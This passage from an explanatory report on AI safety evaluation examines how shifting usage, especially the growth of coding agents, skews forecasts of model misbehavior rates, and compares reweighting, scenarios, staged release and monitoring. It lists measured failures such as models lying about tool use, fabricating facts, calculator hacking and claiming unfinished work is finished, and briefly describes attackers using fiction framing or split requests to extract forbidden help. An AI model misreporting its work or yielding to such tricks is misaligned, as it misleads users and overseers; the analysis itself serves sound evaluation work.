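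The weekly figures support that advice less than they appear to because, besides OpenAI's changes to its system prompts, chance probably accounts for some of the movement. If the weekly figures come from the same samples as the forecasts, GPT-5.2's 200,000 conversations over seven weeks amount to fewer than 30,000 a week. A behavior with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would then appear in the sample only once or twice a week, and its weekly rate could double or fall to zero with no change in the model or its users.

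### Replaying conversations from 2023 and 2024

WildChat, the public collection of chats, is a harder test. Its conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when people got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting the project publish their chats. In the sample OpenAI used, about two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

OpenAI had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 WildChat conversations. On average, the resulting rates were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat rates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behavior 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Chats two or three years old were therefore still fairly informative about today's ordinary failures.

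Sheahan and Carroll, writing about the same project, give an average error of 3.6 instead of 2.44, mostly because the two averages cover different things. The 3.6 is for misaligned behaviors only, such as lying about tools, while the 2.44 also includes disallowed content. The paper's figure for misaligned behaviors alone is 2.5. Sheahan and Carroll also tested two older models, o3 and GPT-5, and in a footnote they attribute the remaining differences, which they call slight, to these additional models. If every model counts equally, those two would need an average error of about 5 to raise 2.5 to 3.6, so "slight" is an understatement. The lists of behaviors also differ a little.

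The average also doesn't show which behaviors had the largest errors. Sheahan and Carroll identified six behaviors as most relevant to agents: lying about tools, fabricating facts, concealing uncertainty, calculator hacking, claiming to work in the background, and claiming to have finished work that isn't finished. They report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the other behaviors. That figure can't be the same kind of average as the 3.6. An error factor is never below 1, so the errors for six of the eight misaligned behaviors would average at least 37, and the average over all eight would be at least 28. The size of the gap is therefore unclear, but its direction is clear because the agent-related forecasts also did significantly worse on a score that allows for small counts.

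Mix shift would produce this pattern, since WildChat contains almost no agent use. The comparison probably understates the problem, because its real rates come from ChatGPT, where agents are much less common than in Codex. Still, old chats can elicit some agent-related behaviors. WildChat prompts elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, presumably because simple questions were enough to trigger it.

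When the mix of uses changes, the ranking of models may change less than their estimated rates of misbehavior. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four laboratories answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply was misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long synthetic conversations to probe for high-stakes misbehavior. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order. Replacing GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's o3 as the judge reversed only 5 of 105 pairs, but because both judges are from OpenAI, this check can't show whether OpenAI's judges favor OpenAI's models.

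Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. Short everyday chats may reveal a general tendency that extends to high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case both methods measure these ordinary faults and neither ranking reveals much about severe risks. They don't know which is right. Under either explanation, WildChat could rank a model too high if it does well in chat but badly as an agent.

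### How use moved in 2025 and 2026

The growth of agents has been the largest recent shift. Codex, which began as OpenAI's coding product and now also does office work, had 1.6 million users in March 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*). By June it had more than 5 million weekly users, over six times the number when OpenAI launched a desktop version in February (Axios, 2026, *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth*).

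The share of use this represents depends heavily on the unit of measurement. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the share of users who tried Codex in the four weeks to June 11, while *AI agents are here for real this time* (Axios, 2026) gives Codex's share of the combined text output of Codex and ChatGPT.

| Group | Share of users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
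| People with individual accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organizations other than OpenAI | 17.3% | 63% |
| OpenAI employees | nearly all, every week | 99.8% |

For people with individual accounts, agents would get less than 1% of the weight in a rate per user and about 16% in a rate per token. Among the outside organizations, the share of users who used agents was barely above zero in August 2025. A developer that weighted its failure rates by use that summer would have given agents almost no weight in that group, where they now produce most of the output.

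In a June report, Anthropic (2026) describes a similar change: most use of Claude was conversation a year earlier, but sessions now increasingly consist of long-running agentic tasks. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee, though this figure comes from a single company that is unusually enthusiastic about its own product.

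In consumer chat, by contrast, the non-work share of ChatGPT messages rose from 53% to over 70% in the year to mid-2025, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of a study by OpenAI and researchers at Harvard and Duke. Messages involving images and other media reached 7.8% of the total after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026 (OpenAI, *From asking to doing*, 2026).

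OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, covers only individual accounts and excludes Codex, so it probably understates technical use. Weights based on it would reflect consumer chat in detail but miss most of the growth in agents.

Some changes in usage were temporary. Anthropic distinguishes *automation*, in which people hand Claude a task, from *augmentation*, in which they work through it together. Automation had overtaken augmentation on Claude.ai by the time of one of Anthropic's 2025 reports. Anthropic reported that augmentation was ahead again in November 2025, with 52% of conversations to automation's 45%, and PPC Land puts augmentation at 53% the following February. The ten most common tasks rose from 23% of Claude.ai traffic to 24% and then, according to The Decoder, fell to 19% within three months. A developer who extrapolated from the earlier figures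 would have forecast both trends wrongly.

Outside studies of individual countries also find large swings in use. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), an analysis of WildChat, finds that writing made up between a third and a half of conversations in many months of 2023 and early 2024 and reached 53.7% in November 2023. The Australian share of the data is small, so chance may explain some of the movement. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, finds that writing and technical help dominated personal use early on and that practical guidance and information seeking grew later.

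### Why the mix moves

New products and tools are the easiest cause to anticipate, because the developer decides when to launch them. OpenAI knew that its image generator was coming, but not how popular it would be. Anthropic lists product changes, including file creation, among the developments that accompanied the swing back to augmentation.

New users are harder to anticipate. The share of ChatGPT messages sent by people over 35 rose in nearly every country over the past year, and by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. By OpenAI's count, the number of Codex users who aren't software developers grew 137-fold from August 2025 among people with individual accounts and 189-fold in organizations outside OpenAI. New users can change how often a model fails within a context type, as well as that type's share of usage. For example, someone who can't read code is less likely to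 notice that an agent is about to delete the wrong folder.

Users also change what they ask as they learn what a model can do. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found from people's ChatGPT histories that each person's range of topics widened steadily, with a marked rise after GPT-4o's release. People also brought up more sensitive subjects over time, such as physical and mental health. The study can't fully separate the effect of better models from that of growing familiarity, since both increase with time, but either would raise the share of conversations in which a bad reply does serious harm.

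Agent use is changing in a similar way. Anthropic estimates that the value of the typical task in Claude Code rose by about 25% in seven months, and OpenAI found that people gave Codex longer tasks between December 2025 and May 2026. Oversight may not keep up, since according to Wilmers and colleagues, even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

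All of this makes the weights depend on the model. If $M$ is the old model and $M'$ the new one, a replay of old conversations estimates the first sum below, while users experience the second:

$$\sum_k w_k(M)\, r_k(M') \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_k w_k(M')\, r_k(M')$$

To find the error from weighting by today's usage, multiply the change in each kind of use's share by the new model's misbehavior rate for that use, then add up the results. The error is worst when use grows fastest where the new model fails most. Ordinary users limit it somewhat, because they tend to give up on uses where they can see the model failing, but they can't react to failures they don't notice, such as a plausible invented fact.

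Adversaries instead move toward the failures. Suppose that 200 of every 100,000 responses go to people trying to extract forbidden help, and that these people know two tricks. They can present the request as fiction or split it into harmless-looking pieces. Against the old model, fiction works 5% of the time and splitting 1%, so 90% of the attempts use fiction. Against the developer's new model, fiction works only 0.5% of the time, but splitting works 3% of the time.

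The old model produced 9.2 successful attacks per 100,000 responses. Replaying the old attempts with the new model gives a forecast of 1.5, a fall of 84%. Once the attackers notice and 90% of them switch to splitting, the actual rate is 5.5, a fall of only 40%. The developer measured both conditional rates correctly, but the forecast was wrong because the old weights reflected attempts to exploit the old model's weak spot.

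Attackers can also keep trying. A trick that works 5% of the time takes 20 attempts on average to succeed. If its success rate falls to 0.5%, it takes 200, but an attacker willing to make that many attempts will probably still get the material. For determined misuse, the share of attackers who eventually succeed is a better measure than the rate of misbehavior per response.

OpenAI's decomposition for GPT-5.4 would have included such switching only if it happened in consumer chats within three weeks of the release. The decomposition is therefore weak evidence about attackers, who may need longer to find a new weakness and tell each other about it.

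### Reweighting to a forecast mix

A developer who expects usage to shift can put the expected shares into the weighting formula. In the invented example, suppose coding agents grow from 4.9% to 40% of responses and everyday questions fall to 59.9%, while the model stays the same.

| Context type | Failures per 100,000 within the type | Share today | Contribution today | Forecast share | Forecast contribution |
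|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 1 | 95% | 0.95 | 59.9% | 0.6 |
| Coding agents | 100 | 4.9% | 4.9 | 40% | 40.0 |
| Conversations with people in crisis | 2,000 | 0.1% | 2.0 | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| All responses | | 100% | 7.85 | 100% | 42.6 |

The overall rate rises more than fivefold, to about 43 per 100,000, and coding agents now produce 94% of the failures.

This forecast is much less precise than the original rate. A sample of 100,000 of today's responses would contain 4,900 from coding agents, with about five failures among them. Each of those responses has to count about eight times to represent the future mix, which also multiplies their sampling error by about eight. The standard error of the overall rate rises from about 3 per 100,000 to about 18. The developer can reduce this error by oversampling coding agents now, in the same way as crisis conversations.

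A larger sample doesn't help with the assumption that conditional rates stay the same. The extra coding work may come from different people doing different tasks. Today's coding agents, the crisis conversations and the remaining everyday questions together contribute about 7.5 failures per 100,000 responses. If $r_{\text{new}}$ is the failure rate per 100,000 in the added coding work, which makes up 35.1% of all responses, then

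$$R = 7.5 + 0.351\, r_{\text{new}}$$

If the added work fails as often as today's, the overall rate is 42.6. If the newcomers mostly ask for simple scripts and the rate is 50, the overall rate is 25. If they hand over long tasks that nobody checks and the rate is 300, the overall rate is 113.

A familiar task can change as people delegate more of it to AI. Anthropic's June report rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. About two thirds of that gap comes from people delegating more when they ask for the same kinds of output, and a third from a different mix of outputs. A typical blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork and a single human prompt in Claude Code. If "writing blog posts" is one context type, that type's share of usage could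 stay constant while most of the human checking disappears.

Reweighting doesn't work for a context type that the data don't contain. The method counts each sampled response of type $k$ as $w'_k / w_k$ responses, where $w'_k$ is the forecast share. If $w_k$ is zero, the ratio is undefined and there are no responses to count. Suppose the developer is about to launch an agent that makes phone calls for its users and expects it to produce 2% of responses. No weighting of old chats can show how often the agent will mislead the person who picks up. The developer can only set a limit by judgment, as for unseen traffic. If the limit is 1,000 failures per 100,000 phone-call responses, phone calls add between 0 and 20 failures per 100,000 responses to the overall rate, which could be more than all of today's failures.

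Writing test calls would narrow that range, but only if they are about as hard for the model as real ones.

### Keeping a forecast current

The easiest remedy is to use the most recent conversations. This removes the error that has built up since an older sample was taken, and OpenAI expects it to reduce the error from changing prompts. But a short window may not be representative. Anthropic found that personal use made up about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Around the US tax filing deadline in April, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A window should therefore cover whole weeks, and a developer should check it for holidays and deadlines. A short window also contains fewer rare failures. Even the most recent sample predates any change in use that the release itself causes.

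Scenario weights deal with changes the developer can foresee. The developer calculates the rate for several plausible mixes of use rather than a single forecast. In the example, if crisis conversations stay at 0.1% and $c$ is the percentage of responses from coding agents, the overall rate per 100,000 is about $3.0 + 0.99c$. If the highest acceptable rate is 20 per 100,000, the model passes until coding agents exceed about 17% of responses. The developer can watch for that point without predicting when it will arrive.

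Scenarios are also useful for comparing models. The successor described earlier has a failure rate of about $2.6 + 0.79c$. At 40% coding it would produce 34 failures per 100,000, against the old model's 43. Because it fails less often in all three types, it is better at every value of $c$, so the case for replacing the old model doesn't depend on the forecast of use, even though the number of failures does.

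Scenarios only cover changes that somebody has thought of. Worst-case weights avoid this by searching for the mix of uses that gives the highest rate. With no restriction, that mix is entirely crisis conversations, with a rate of 2,000 per 100,000, which doesn't help with decisions. The developer therefore has to limit how far the shares can move. If no share can more than double, the worst mix has 0.2% crisis conversations and 9.8% coding agents, and the rate is 14.7. If shares can grow up to tenfold, the rate is 69.5.

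The tenfold limit gives the same answer as sorting today's responses by the failure rate of their type and averaging those rates over the worst tenth. That tenth consists of all the crisis conversations, all the coding agents and a few everyday questions. The method covers the 40% scenario without anyone having predicted it, since coding agents would have grown only about eightfold. It also suits adversaries, who look for the type with the highest failure rate. But the limit is arbitrary, and the method still assumes that each type's failure rate stays the same and gives no weight to types that don't exist yet. A high limit can also make almost any product look unacceptable.

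In a staged release, the developer gives the new model to a small group first and measures what happens. This is the only remedy that can reveal new users' requests and the new model's failure rates before most people have access. If a product gives 100 million replies a day, a 1% release would produce a million a day. At the example's rate, about 78 of those would be failures, which is plenty for measuring ordinary misbehavior.

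The first group is seldom typical, though. Vaughan describes patterns in Codex use that appeared among OpenAI's employees in the first quarter of 2026, in business accounts by the second, and later among individuals. This supports using early adopters as a preview, but the eventual mix of uses may differ from theirs. Axios notes that OpenAI's employees are meant to show what people do when cost, access and training no longer hold them back, and most customers still face those limits. The developer should therefore weight the first group's conditional rates by usage shares that fit the wider public. A staged release also reveals little about adversarial weak spots if the first group doesn't include attackers.

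Measurement after release corrects whatever the other remedies miss, as long as it continues. In the GPT-5.4 study, OpenAI stopped measuring after three weeks, but many of the shifts described above took months.

A developer can measure continuously without grading millions of replies by monitoring shares of use, which are far easier to track than failure rates because they are so much larger. If coding agents rose from 4.9% to 6% of responses, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 600 coding-agent responses instead of 490, a difference too large to blame on chance. The overall failure rate would rise only from 7.85 to about 8.9 per 100,000, and the developer would have to grade more than 5 million responses for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A change in shares can therefore serve as an early warning before failures accumulate.

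The warning covers only changes in each type's share of use. If attackers switch tricks, or users stop checking their agents' work, the rate of misbehavior within a type can rise while the shares stay the same. To catch that, the developer has to keep grading a fixed number of replies from each risky type, however small its share of use.
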